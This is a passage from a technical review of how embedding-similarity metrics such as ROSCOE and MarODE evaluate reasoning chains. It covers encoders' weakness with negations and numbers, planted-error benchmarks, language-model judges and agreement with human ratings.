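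Cosine similarity carries some information about entailment. Adeola measured it on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled for inference. The average was 0.52 when the second sentence followed from the first, 0.43 when it was neutral and 0.30 when it was a contradiction. The averages fall in the right order probably because people who write a contradiction often describe a different scene, in different words. Contradictions that keep the same words are harder to detect with cosine similarity.

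### A changed number or an added "not"

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight general-purpose encoders from the GTE, BGE, E5 and mxbai families, and two older ones, on STSB, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. Cao used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white", for example. Cao then checked whether the original sentence was closer to its negation or to the other sentence in the pair.

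When people had rated two sentences as nearly unrelated, a sentence was closer to its own negation than to the other sentence in 99.3% of cases. This is reasonable, since a sentence and its negation at least share a topic. But the negation was also closer in 51.6% of cases when the rating was between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning the two sentences were roughly equivalent, and in about 23% of cases when the rating was above 0.8. For example, an encoder from the GTE family gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a cosine of 0.94 with its negation and only 0.82 with a sentence that people considered almost identical in meaning.

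Cao also used a harder test, SemAntoNeg, in which an encoder must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations with antonyms. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time. The eight newer encoders averaged 58.6%. The older all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the encoders Golovneva and colleagues tried in ROSCOE, scored 31.3%.

In a long sentence, adding "not" may change the similarity score even less. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the SONAR encoder to compare a 44-word sentence from US federal regulations, which states that additional funding "may be available", with two altered versions. The cosine similarity to the original was 0.96 for the version with "may very well be available" and 0.98 for the one with "may not be available". The affirmative version adds two words and the negation only one, so the cosine may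 simply reflect how much of the wording changed. This is a single example, but it fits Cao's results.

Encoders have similar trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", one answer names a stock with a ratio of 220 and the other names a stock with a ratio of 180. An encoder succeeds if the correct answer has the higher cosine similarity to the question. Across 13 encoders and 18 ways of writing the numbers, the average success rate was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56% and older ones 51%. The average was 62% for short decimals such as 0.8 and 50% for four-digit integers.

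The rest of the sentence seems to make a number harder to detect in the embedding. Deng and colleagues embedded one sentence about a shareholding with each whole number from 1 to 1,000 filled in. The cosines between neighbouring versions were almost all close to 1, unlike those between the bare numbers. Encoders also generally did better when the question was shortened to "Which number is above 200?"

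To pass this test, the encoder has to place 220 closer than 180 to a question about exceeding 200, which takes more than detecting that a number has changed. Adeola's main experiment is closer to what ROSCOE's reference-based scores depend on. A language model rewrote more than 83,000 short texts, including encyclopedia passages, scientific abstracts and stories, in two ways. One version kept all the facts but changed the style. The other kept almost all the wording but changed one fact, for example by replacing magnesium with beryllium, altering a number, reversing a condition or swapping the order of two events.

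On 8,327 test texts, a small 80-million-parameter encoder gave the false version a higher cosine similarity to the original than the faithful version in 99.58% of cases. The false versions averaged 0.992 and the faithful ones 0.827. Length accounts for part of this gap, since the faithful versions were about five times as long as the originals. But the false versions still scored 0.12 higher on average in the quarter of cases where the faithful version had gained the least length. A wrong solution that follows the reference closely, like the pencil chain with 38 in place of 36, is the same kind of altered copy.

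### Order, dependence and new conclusions

ROSCOE's step-level alignment scores match each step separately, so changing the order of the steps does not affect them. If a chain were reordered so that it used a total before calculating it, its Faithfulness-Step, Reasoning Alignment, Redundancy and Missing Step scores would stay the same. Only scores that process the chain as continuous text, such as Info-Chain and Perplexity-Chain, can change with the order of the steps.

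The scores also don't measure whether one step depends on another. *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (Ye, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of link in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Given the current state of a proof, an encoder has to find the facts that the next step needs. The test's score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right facts appear near the top of the first ten results. The best encoder scored 0.143, but it scored 0.855 on finding duplicate questions on MathOverflow, a forum for mathematicians. The formal notation may explain some of the difference, although the same encoder scored 0.653 on another task that involved Lean's library. A step may also share little wording with the fact it needs, whereas duplicate questions resemble each other.

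A useful chain must also draw conclusions that its source doesn't state. But a correct new conclusion, like "Gary is nice" in the logic puzzle, and an invented fact can both have low similarity to the source. The best-match rule uses only similarity, so it can't distinguish them.

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested a score built on the same rule: 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between an answer and any document supplied with the question. Sinha also tested a token-matching score, an inference model and a combination of all three. In each test, Sinha set the cut-off to catch about 95% of the false answers and counted the correct answers it wrongly flagged.

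When the false answers were taken from other questions, the combined score flagged no correct answers as false. When ChatGPT had written plausible false answers, the best-match cosine flagged every correct answer, as did a larger encoder from OpenAI and the single inference model. This suggests that plausible errors are much harder to detect than the unrelated propositions in the test by Li and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a grader, flagged only 7% of the correct answers but caught only 67% of the false ones. Sinha estimates that at that lower catch rate, the embedding-based method would have flagged about 78% of the correct answers. These were answers to questions about documents. Errors in a reasoning chain would probably be even harder to detect, because a chain has to draw more new conclusions.

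### One reference and many correct routes

Comparing a chain with a reference chain makes new conclusions less of a problem, because the reference contains some of them too. But it penalizes correct chains that use a different method, like the pencil solution that counts in boxes. Even a perfect encoder would not remove this penalty, because the two solutions consist of different statements.

Encoders also struggle with the easier task of recognizing the same mathematical statement in different words. Ye and colleagues collected 270 pairs of equivalent statements, each pair drawn from two fields of mathematics. One pair defines the identity map, which leaves everything as it is. The set-theory version describes what the map does to each element of a set, while the category-theory version describes what happens when it is combined with other maps. The best existing encoder ranked the equivalent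 statement first in 25% of cases and in the top ten in 77%. Statements tended to cluster by field because each field has its own vocabulary.

Ye and colleagues edited the pairs to make their wording less similar, so the test is deliberately hard. Two solutions to a school problem about pencils would usually share more words. *MathNet* (2026) reports a similar weakness for complete problems. In a collection of 117,088 problems and synthetic variants, the best encoders ranked the equivalent version of a problem first only about 5% of the time. Google's Gemini encoder usually ranked another problem first, but it placed the equivalent version in the top ten in 84% of cases.

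Comparing a chain with several references and keeping the best match would reduce the penalty for an unusual solution, but someone would have to anticipate and write out the different solutions. A faulty chain could also still score well if it were a slightly altered copy of any one reference.

### Missing from the embedding, or present but not read out

When a negation or a changed number barely affects the cosine, the encoder may have lost the information, or the embedding may contain it in a form that the cosine hardly reflects. A high cosine is compatible with both explanations. Suppose two embeddings have length 1 and are identical except for one entry, which is 0.1 for the affirmative sentence and −0.1 for the negated one. Their cosine is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, yet the sign of that entry is enough to tell them apart.

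Several experiments suggest that much of the information is present in the embeddings. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained a system to reconstruct short texts from their embeddings. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. An exact match must reproduce any number or "not" in the text. The same encoder scored only 52.7% on the whole-number questions in the test by Deng and colleagues. However, the reconstructed texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and more than half were not recovered exactly.

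Cao's repair for negation supports the same explanation. The method leaves the encoder unchanged and weights each entry of the embedding according to how much it helps, on average across the training examples, to place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. With weights learned from only 200 SemAntoNeg examples, the average score of the eight newer encoders rose from 59.2% to 73.7%, and with 1,000 examples it reached 75.2%.

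This fixes only part of the problem, since about a quarter of the answers were still wrong. The weights also depend on the kind of negation in the training examples. Weights learned from the simple negations in STSB raised the SemAntoNeg average only from 58.6% to 61.0%. On STSB itself, they raised the rate at which encoders chose the paraphrase over the negation from 77.3% to 81.9%, but lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point on a 100-point scale.

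Two other studies found the same mismatch outside negation, although neither used encoders trained for sentence similarity. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compared different ways of embedding the same sentence with models from the BERT family. In two of the models, the average of the token embeddings was almost at right angles to the embedding of a special summary token. Yet the two embeddings performed about equally well on many language tasks. In one of these models, a system trained to recognize sentence structure from one kind of embedding also worked on the other.

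Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, studied the internal states of three chat models playing 30 different characters. A simple classifier identified the character with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.97, depending on the model, while a method based on cosine similarity reached only 0.56 to 0.77. No such large gap appeared when the task was to judge the sentiment of single sentences, so cosine similarity does not always miss what an embedding contains.

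Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, found that both explanations apply to CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in the same space. When a caption asked for "no" object of a certain kind, images without the object scored higher than images with it only about 12% of the time. Alshehri and colleagues split the caption's embedding into a part that came from the named object and a remainder. The remainder contained a usable signal for "no", and amplifying it raised that rate to about 66%. For captions with "neither A nor B", the remainder pointed towards images that contained the objects, so amplifying it could not help.

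If the information is missing from the embeddings, the encoder itself has to change. Adeola retrained the small encoder on texts with altered facts, which raised the share of cases where the faithful version got the higher cosine from 0.42% to 29.37%. The faithful version now scored slightly higher on average, but the false version still scored higher in most cases. Retraining also reduced the accuracy of a classifier that used the embeddings to sort SNLI pairs into entailment, neutral and contradiction from 71% to 53%, because the encoder had learned to penalize sentences for leaving out details. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also retrains encoders, using sets of three contrasting texts written by a language model. ROSCOE's own training on altered solutions follows the same approach.

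If the information is present, one can keep the encoder and replace the plain cosine. Cao's weights do this for negation. Sun and colleagues reduced each internal state to the ten directions most useful for telling the characters apart, which raised the AUC of the cosine-based method by 0.11 to 0.14. *Role-Aware Neural Convex Divergence Heads for Asymmetric Representation Learning* (2026) replaces the cosine with a learned measure that, unlike cosine, can give different values for "A to B" and "B to A". Alshehri and colleagues handled negation outside the similarity score. They used CLIP to estimate the probability p that an object is in the image and scored "no object" as 1 − p, which raised the success rate for such captions from 11.2% to 88.7%.

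All of these repairs target a known distinction, and most need training examples of it. None would be enough to catch arithmetic errors. Even if an embedding preserved every character of "3 × 12 = 38", finding the error would still require doing the multiplication.

### Where similarity fits the task

Some faults in a reasoning chain, such as repetition, are matters of similarity. If step 5 repeats step 2, the resemblance holds in both directions, so a symmetric measure is appropriate. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) found that cosine works well for tasks of this kind, in which the two texts have interchangeable roles.

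Encoders are good at recognizing the same content in a different style. In another of Adeola's tests, the small encoder, before retraining, ranked a restyled version of a text above a text with different content 99.87% of the time. This helps find a step that repeats an earlier one in new words. Differences in topic are also easy to detect, as Sinha's swapped answers show, so similarity can help find a step that has drifted from the problem. It can also help find copied sentences and parts of the source that the chain never mentions.

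Embedding similarity can replace an inference model to check whether several texts agree. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) describes a method that samples several answers to one question and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the answer may be made up. Comparing the answers by embedding similarity instead of with an inference model did not make the method worse at detecting made-up answers.

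The weakness with numbers and negations can still cause errors in these tasks. If a chain calculates "3 × 12 = 38" and then corrects itself with "3 × 12 = 36", the two steps are nearly identical in wording. A repetition score would probably penalize the correction as a repeat, even though it fixes the error.

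## Tests with deliberately planted errors

Changing a number or adding a "not" barely changes the embeddings that general-purpose encoders produce, yet ROSCOE has near-perfect published results on planted errors. The two findings are easier to reconcile when we look at which errors produced those results.

Planting errors lets researchers control the mix of error types. *ReasoningLens* (2026), which introduces a tool for inspecting long reasoning chains, planted its test errors because models' natural errors are very unevenly spread across types.

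### ROSCOE's diagnostic datasets

Golovneva and colleagues used reference chains from six of the seven datasets they had trained the encoder on. They left out StrategyQA because its test portion has no reference chains. They altered half of the chains with the twelve rules. For each score and each rule, they computed Somers' D, which is positive here if the unaltered chains tend to score higher.

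The main comparison is reference-free and gives the highest statistically significant D in each family of scores. The table shows these values for the alignment family with three encoders, next to the best older metric. PRISM and BARTScore, two of the older metrics, use a text-generating model to estimate how probable one text is given another.

| Dataset | Best older metric | Fine-tuned encoder | SimCSE, untuned | all-mpnet-base-v2, untuned | Alteration behind the fine-tuned value |
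|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 0.45 (PRISM) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | repeated step |
| MATH | 0.28 (CTC) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | repeated step |
| AQUA | 0.32 (BARTScore) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | repeated step |
| EQASC | 0.49 (CTC) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | repeated step |
| ProofWriter | 0.51 (CTC) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | inserted step |
| ASDIV | 0.40 (CTC) | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.20 | shuffled operations |

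All four values above 0.9 come from the Repetition-Token score on chains where a step was repeated word for word. Any encoder gives identical sentences the same embedding, so extra training of the encoder makes little difference here. The result on EQASC is perfect because its chains combine largely unrelated facts, so no unaltered chain looks repetitive. In the other datasets, some unaltered chains contain similar steps and also score low. The untuned encoders did badly on ASDIV, whose solutions are single equations with no steps to repeat.

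Taking the maximum also favours ROSCOE. Its alignment family has four reference-free scores, and eleven of the rules apply to MATH, so the family's 0.94 is the best of 44 values, whereas each older metric's maximum is the best of only eleven.

### Results for each type of error

Info-Chain, which compares the embedding of the whole chain with that of the whole source, responds to the widest range of alterations. Its results on MATH depend strongly on the fine-tuning.

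| Alteration | SimCSE, untuned | all-mpnet-base-v2, untuned | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a step | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Insert a step from another chain | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Remove a step | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Shuffle all steps | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Swap two steps | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Negate a step | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Introduce a grammar error | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
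| Replace one number | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Replace one operation | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| Shuffle all numbers | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Shuffle all operations | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

The untuned results agree with the research on sentence similarity. The fine-tuned encoder does much better, but it was trained using the same rules for planting errors. The test therefore shows that it recognizes familiar alterations in new problems, but not whether it would recognize a fault that arose in some other way.

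Several scores that don't use embeddings also detect the errors they were designed for. Source-Consistency, which uses an inference model, has a D of 0.86 for negated steps on EntailmentBank and 0.78 on EQASC, but only 0.22 on MATH. The Grammar score has a D of 0.86 for grammar errors on EQASC and 0.39 on MATH.

Some scores improve when an error is planted. Perplexity-Chain has a D of −0.69 for repeated steps on EQASC, because a sentence is easier for a language model to predict when it has just appeared. The repetition scores have a D of −1.00 for removed steps on EQASC, meaning the shortened chains consistently scored better than the intact ones. Averaging all the scores into one grade would mix these effects with the useful ones.

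The main gap is removed steps, which the reference-free scores do not detect consistently, as Golovneva and colleagues acknowledge. Even with the fine-tuned encoder, Info-Chain's D for this alteration is 0.44 on EntailmentBank, 0.22 on MATH, 0.10 on EQASC and 0.03 on AQUA.

Some alterations leave the reasoning intact, so a low value isn't always a failure. In the logic puzzle about Gary, swapping "Gary is red" and "All red things are nice" does no harm, but the test would still label the chain as faulty. Golovneva and colleagues give a related explanation for the lower scores on ProofWriter, where facts and rules can appear in a different order and still lead to the correct answer.

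### When the reference chain is available

With a reference chain, several ROSCOE scores reach a D of 1.00 on every dataset, as do ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The test is much easier in this form because the unaltered chains are the reference chains themselves, so a metric only has to give identical texts its top score and all others a lower one.

In the pencil problem, the reference chain scores 1 on Reasoning Alignment when compared with itself. Chain A, the copy with 38 in place of 36, scores 0.9825, and that small difference is enough to count as a complete success. The diagnostic datasets contain no chains like Chain B, which solves the problem correctly by counting in boxes but scores much lower. A perfect D on this test is therefore not evidence that a metric can distinguish a faulty chain from a correct one in different words.

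Some metrics miss even easy planted errors. As expected, ROUGE-1 has a D of 0 for shuffled steps on MATH. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L all have a D of 0 when one operation is replaced, which suggests that they do not count symbols such as + and ×.

### Several errors in one chain

Golovneva and colleagues also planted one, two or three randomly chosen errors in chains from MATH and EntailmentBank, and measured how well each score tracked the number of errors. The alignment and semantic similarity families behaved consistently on both datasets, while the correlations of the older metrics were low and erratic. On MATH, the older metrics and ROSCOE's language coherence scores hardly responded to additional errors. But the number of errors only roughly measures damage, since one wrong operation can ruin a solution that would still be correct with two grammar mistakes.

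None of these results provides a cut-off that works on every dataset. On EntailmentBank, an Info-Chain score of about 0.95 separates chains with a repeated step from unaltered ones. On EQASC, the same cut-off would flag almost every chain, including the correct ones. Somers' D doesn't reveal this problem because Golovneva and colleagues computed it separately for each dataset.

### MarODE and a different set of alterations

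A March 2026 study tested ROSCOE on planted errors that ROSCOE's designers had not chosen. The study introduced a rival metric, MarODE, whose code ojasiiitd published on GitHub as *Markovian ODE-Guided Scoring for Offline Reasoning Trace Evaluation*. MarODE weights its coherence, quality and evidence components equally.

For coherence, an encoder embeds each step, and the cosines determine the probability of jumping from step i to step j:

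P(i → j) = e^(cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ e^(cos(eᵢ, eₖ)/τ), over all steps k other than i

The program simulates 256 random walks that begin in the first third of the chain. The score is the share of jumps that land on a neighbouring step, so it is high if each step most resembles the steps next to it. Jumps backwards count as much as jumps forwards, so a chain in reverse order would get the same score as the original if the walks could start anywhere.

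Half of the quality component measures redundancy. For each pair of steps, the program counts the number d of words that occur in only one of the two. The pair's penalty is e^(−d/4), which is 1 for identical sets of words and 0.37 if d is 4. The redundancy score is 1 minus the average penalty.

The other half measures direction. An inference model compares each step with the one before and estimates the probabilities of entailment and contradiction, which give a signal S = (p_entail − p_contr + 1)/2. A "belief" p starts at 0.5 and then follows a differential equation:

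dp/dt = ρ (S − 0.5) p (1 − p)

The constant ρ sets how fast the belief p changes. If each step lasts one unit of time, it adds ρ(S − 0.5) to the logarithm of p/(1 − p). With ρ = 1 and signals of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, these additions sum to 0.4 and the belief ends at 0.60. Two steps that follow from their predecessors therefore outweigh one that contradicts its predecessor, whereas ROSCOE's Self-Consistency score depends on the worst pair of steps.

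For the evidence component, the program finds the evidence sentence closest to each step. If their cosine similarity is above a threshold, the step's score starts at 0.5, then rises if the inference model detects entailment or falls if it detects contradiction.

The MarODE study used 8,600 political claims from two fact-checking datasets, LIAR and PolitiFact. Five open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters each wrote three chains per claim, with one, two or four worked examples in the prompt, for a total of 25,800 chains per model. The prompt included the evidence and the correct verdict, so the models were justifying a known answer.

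The developers then applied zero to six of fourteen alterations to each chain. They intended these to resemble how human reasoning degrades, and most leave the text fluent. Examples include a conclusion without support, a confusion between "possible" and "necessary", a distorted "all" or "some", a swapped key concept and an irrelevant digression. Others, such as duplicated or reordered steps, are closer to ROSCOE's rules, and one inserts stray hyphens. Each alteration lowers the chain's label by 0.1, from 1.0 for an unaltered chain to 0.4 for one with six.

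ROSCOE's Somers' D on this test was about 0.10 to 0.14, compared with 0.24 to 0.29 for MarODE. MarODE's developers report a gain of 235% to 279% over combined ROSCOE scores, which fits these ranges only if it means 2.35 to 2.79 times as high. Both metrics scored far below the near-perfect values in ROSCOE's own tests.

### Why ROSCOE's values fell

The MarODE paper concludes that ROSCOE is tied to the mechanical alterations it was designed for. This is plausible, but two differences between the studies would lower the values even if the alterations were similar.

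ROSCOE reports the highest values across individual alterations, whereas MarODE's test mixes all of them. If each altered MATH chain in ROSCOE's test had received one of the eleven alterations at random, D would have been the average in the table above. For Info-Chain with all-mpnet-base-v2, that average is 0.14, about the same as in the MarODE study.

The developers also used a different encoder, running both MarODE and ROSCOE with the small, general-purpose all-MiniLM-L6-v2 instead of the encoder that Golovneva and colleagues had fine-tuned. This compares the two metrics under the same conditions, but it removes the part of ROSCOE that raised the average for Info-Chain from 0.06 to 0.62. No result shows how the fine-tuned encoder performs on the fourteen new alterations, so it is unknown whether its training carries over to them.

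The ROSCOE scores came from the developers' own scripts, but the instructions by ojasiiitd leave the set-up unclear. The command under the heading "ROSCOE-SS" runs a script named for the SA family, and vice versa. One of these scripts receives an inference model instead of a sentence encoder. This may only be a mistake in the instructions, but if the experiments used the same settings, one of ROSCOE's two embedding families ran with a model that was not trained for sentence similarity.

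The labels are debatable too. Stray hyphens lower a chain's label as much as an unsupported conclusion does, so a metric that rightly ignored them would score worse. The chains also came from models that may have made mistakes. The developers checked that each chain had the required format, but an unaltered chain received the top label whether or not its reasoning was sound. For *ReasoningLens*, by contrast, researchers first used GPT-5.4 to remove chains that already contained errors, then reviewed the altered ones by hand and kept 130.

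In both studies, the people who designed the metric also designed the test, and their metric performed best. This could happen without any intent to favour the metric, because a designer's view of what makes a chain bad shapes both the metric and the planted errors. MarODE penalizes shared words, and two of its fourteen alterations duplicate steps or definitions. It also measures whether neighbouring steps resemble each other, and another alteration changes their order. An inserted antonym is the kind of fault its inference model can detect. The comparison would be more convincing if a third group had chosen the errors.

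### MarODE's comparison with human ratings

Human ratings offer a partial check on this problem. Three experts rated 600 chains, 150 each from EntailmentBank, ProofWriter, GSM8K and StrategyQA. On a scale from 1 to 5, they answered six questions about logical progression, clarity, support from the evidence, whether the verdict follows and overall quality. The second and third questions are worded identically in the published questionnaire, although the accompanying description suggests one of them should have been about redundancy.

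MarODE's scores correlated significantly with the ratings on all four datasets. Correlations for ROSCOE and the other baselines varied by task, and many were not significant or were negative. This is evidence that MarODE works outside political fact-checking. But the developers describe these chains as high-quality reference data, so most of them were presumably correct. The ratings would then reflect clarity and style more than errors, and a metric could correlate well with them without being able to distinguish sound arguments from flawed ones.

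The evidence component added little, and in several settings coherence and quality did better without it. The developers suggest that evidence may be a secondary factor in reasoning quality, or that their alterations tested it poorly because they changed only the steps.

### The language-model judge

The study also tested a prompted language model as a grader, which scored below ROSCOE on the planted errors. Given the choice of model and prompt, this result does not reliably show that similarity scores are better than language models at judging reasoning.

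The judge was the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade other models' answers. Kim, Suk and colleagues (*Prometheus 2*, 2024) trained it to write feedback and then give a whole-number score from 1 to 5, using a rubric that describes each score. They cite earlier findings that both written feedback and a reference answer bring such scores closer to human ones. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), which tested a larger version, kept the developers' rubric format and five-point scale for this reason.

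The MarODE prompt uses a different format, requiring a score from 0.00 to 1.00 with two decimal places and allowing no explanation. Its rubric lists five labels, from "Outstanding" to "Critically Flawed", but no criteria for assigning them. The prompt gives the judge the claim, the verdict and the evidence, but no reference chain.

MarODE's developers chose this judge because they considered it comparable to larger models such as GPT-4, but the results of Kim and colleagues don't quite support this. On FLASK, a set of general instructions with human ratings, the small model's scores had a correlation of 0.545 with the human ones, compared with 0.679 for the GPT-4 version of the time. Both models had a reference answer.

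Tied scores may have lowered the judge's result further, because frequent ties pull Somers' D towards 0. When the developers compared the judge's scores for chains written with different numbers of worked examples, the median difference was exactly zero in all three comparisons, which suggests that it often gave the same score.

The graded labels may also be unsuitable for some judges. *WorkflowPerturb* (2026) damaged 10%, 30% or 50% of planned workflows for teams of AI agents. When steps were missing, a language-model judge's average score fell by about 0.28 between the 10% and 30% levels but by only 0.04 between 30% and 50%. Such a judge can detect damage but can hardly distinguish between the more severe levels. It would do poorly on the MarODE test even if it separated damaged chains from sound ones, because many of the test's comparisons are between chains with different numbers of errors.

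The result therefore applies to a small 2024 model with an unsuitable prompt. It is weak evidence about larger or newer models, or about a grader allowed to explain its reasoning before giving a score.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

A planted-error test can show whether a metric responds to a known change. If Info-Chain with an untuned encoder doesn't respond to a wrong number in a controlled test, there is little reason to rely on it to find wrong numbers elsewhere. Success is harder to interpret, because the metric may be responding to a feature of the planted errors that real errors lack.

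Altered chains may differ in style from unaltered ones, so a grader could detect them without checking the mathematics. To keep the style consistent, *EST-PRM* (2026), a test for trained step graders, used the same model to write the chains and then insert errors in the middle. The researchers also dropped alterations that were invalid or ambiguous.

Planted errors need checking because some turn out not to be errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used a language model to insert errors into scientific papers. The researchers examined 40 of the insertions by hand and judged 33 to be real errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) has annotators compare each altered text with its original and mark the change as valid, invalid or ambiguous.

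Real errors also affect the steps that follow. ROSCOE's rule for replacing one number could turn the pencil solution into "3 × 12 = 38 pencils in all. 36 − 6 = 30 pencils left", where the second step no longer fits the first. A model that miscalculates is more likely to carry the 38 into its later steps, as Chain A does. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) takes account of such dependencies. It tests its method on errors planted early, late or evenly in the chain, and separately on naturally occurring errors.

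To create an omission, ROSCOE's rule removes a step and leaves the gap. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) instead removes a sentence on which the verdict depends and edits the surrounding text so that it still reads smoothly. This is probably closer to the omissions readers encounter in practice, since a model that skips a step rarely leaves an obvious gap.

Planted errors can come close to real ones if the task is narrow. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used a program that imitated a model's mistakes in multiplication. For 100 chains with calculation errors, the program generated 10,000 artificial errors at the point where each chain had gone wrong. These included nearly all of the mistakes the model had made. Yet training on such errors did not teach models to correct their own.

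ROSCOE's highest values come from repeated steps, but experts found repetition in only 10 of the 965 model-written chains they labelled. They found a missing step, which the reference-free scores detect least reliably, in 396. Most of ROSCOE's correlations with the experts' labels were only moderate on the labelled chains.

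## Agreement with human ratings

Human ratings let researchers test a metric on naturally occurring errors rather than deliberately inserted ones. A high correlation with these ratings means that the metric ranks reasoning chains similarly to the raters, which is only partly the same as finding errors.

In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (2021), Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie made an early comparison of automatic scores with people's ratings of explanations. According to *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021), embedding-based metrics, especially BLEURT, had distinctly higher correlations with the ratings than BLEU, an older metric that counts shared word sequences. But BLEURT's developers trained it to model human judgements of text, so its higher correlations don't show that cosine similarity alone matches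 people's ratings. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey that also cites the study, warns that automatic metrics often correlate poorly with human judgements of explanations and recommends at least a small human evaluation in every study.

Agreement also depends on which quality people rate. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) compared BLEU and BERTScore with human votes on explanations for commonsense questions. Both metrics tracked the votes on grammar but clearly diverged from those on sufficiency and conciseness. People approved of a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores, a problem that BERTScore reduced but did not remove.

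### ROSCOE's five human-judged sets

Golovneva and colleagues had five expert annotators judge 965 reasoning chains from five datasets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. In ESNLI, the model must decide whether a situation supports a claim. CosmosQA and SemEval ask commonsense questions about everyday stories. All the chains came from GPT-3-generation models.

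The annotators rated each chain's overall quality and coherence from 1 to 5, then answered yes or no for each type of error. Each example took about two and a half minutes on average. Golovneva and colleagues had first tried anonymous crowd workers but struggled to get accurate labels from them, even at average rates above $30 an hour.

The main results give the highest statistically significant Somers' D that each family of scores reached on any error type. On GSM8K, these values range from 0.39 to 0.64 for the two embedding families, depending on the encoder. The table shows the highest value for each dataset and where it came from, with the equivalent maximum for the older metrics in the last column.

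| Dataset | Chains | Highest D | Score and encoder | Error type | Chains with this error | Best older metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 210 | 0.82 | Repetition-Step, fine-tuned | redundancy | 25 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | 200 | 0.64 | Repetition-Step, SimCSE | redundancy | 13 | 0.26 |
| ESNLI | 151 | 0.80 | Repetition-Token, all-mpnet-base-v2 | hallucination | 4 | 0.65 |
| CosmosQA | 195 | 0.66 | Repetition-Step, SimCSE | redundancy | 15 | 0.28 |
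| SemEval | 209 | 0.54 | Repetition-Step, SimCSE | redundancy | 19 | none positive |

All five maxima come from repetition scores, which also produced most of the highest values on planted errors. Here they mostly track redundancy. Chain length may partly explain this, since a longer chain has more room for an unnecessary step and more pairs of steps, so its most similar pair will tend to be closer.

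Redundant chains often get better scores from metrics that compare a chain with the source. On DROP, Info-Step with the fine-tuned encoder has a D of −0.58 for redundancy and ROUGE-L has −0.75, where a negative D means that redundant chains tend to score better. One example is the DROP chain that copied most of the Azov passage.

Some of these values are based on very few chains. Only four ESNLI chains contained a hallucination, so each has a quarter of the weight in the D of 0.80. If one of the four moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, D would fall by 0.5. Only two GSM8K chains contained a repeated step. Self-Consistency, which is designed to find contradictions, has a D of 0.98 for repetition because both chains happened to score low.

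As with the planted errors, choosing the highest value inflates the results. There are 23 versions of the reference-free scores, counting each encoder separately, and nine error types on GSM8K, so the 0.64 for GSM8K is the highest significant value out of 207. Even if no score were related to any error, about ten of these values would pass the usual 5% significance test.

The fine-tuned encoder produced the highest value only on DROP, whereas fine-tuning had greatly improved Info-Chain on the planted errors. On the human-judged GSM8K chains, Info-Chain with the fine-tuned encoder correlates significantly with only one error type, redundancy. Its D for overall quality is 0.10, which is not significant. GSM8K was not among the encoder's training datasets, so the drop could come from the unfamiliar problems as well as from the real errors.

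### Choosing one score in advance

Anyone grading new chains has to pick a score before seeing human labels. Golovneva and colleagues report the results for each score separately, so readers can check how much the choice matters. The table covers overall quality and includes the reference-free score that did best on each dataset. D is calculated only from pairs of chains with different human ratings.

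| Score and encoder | GSM8K | ESNLI | DROP | CosmosQA | SemEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition-Step, SimCSE | **0.32** | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Info-Step, SimCSE | 0.06 | **0.30** | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Grammar | −0.13 | 0.06 | **0.22** | 0.09 | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| Source-Consistency | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | **0.18** | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Faithfulness-Step, all-mpnet-base-v2 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.01 | **0.20** | 0.09 |

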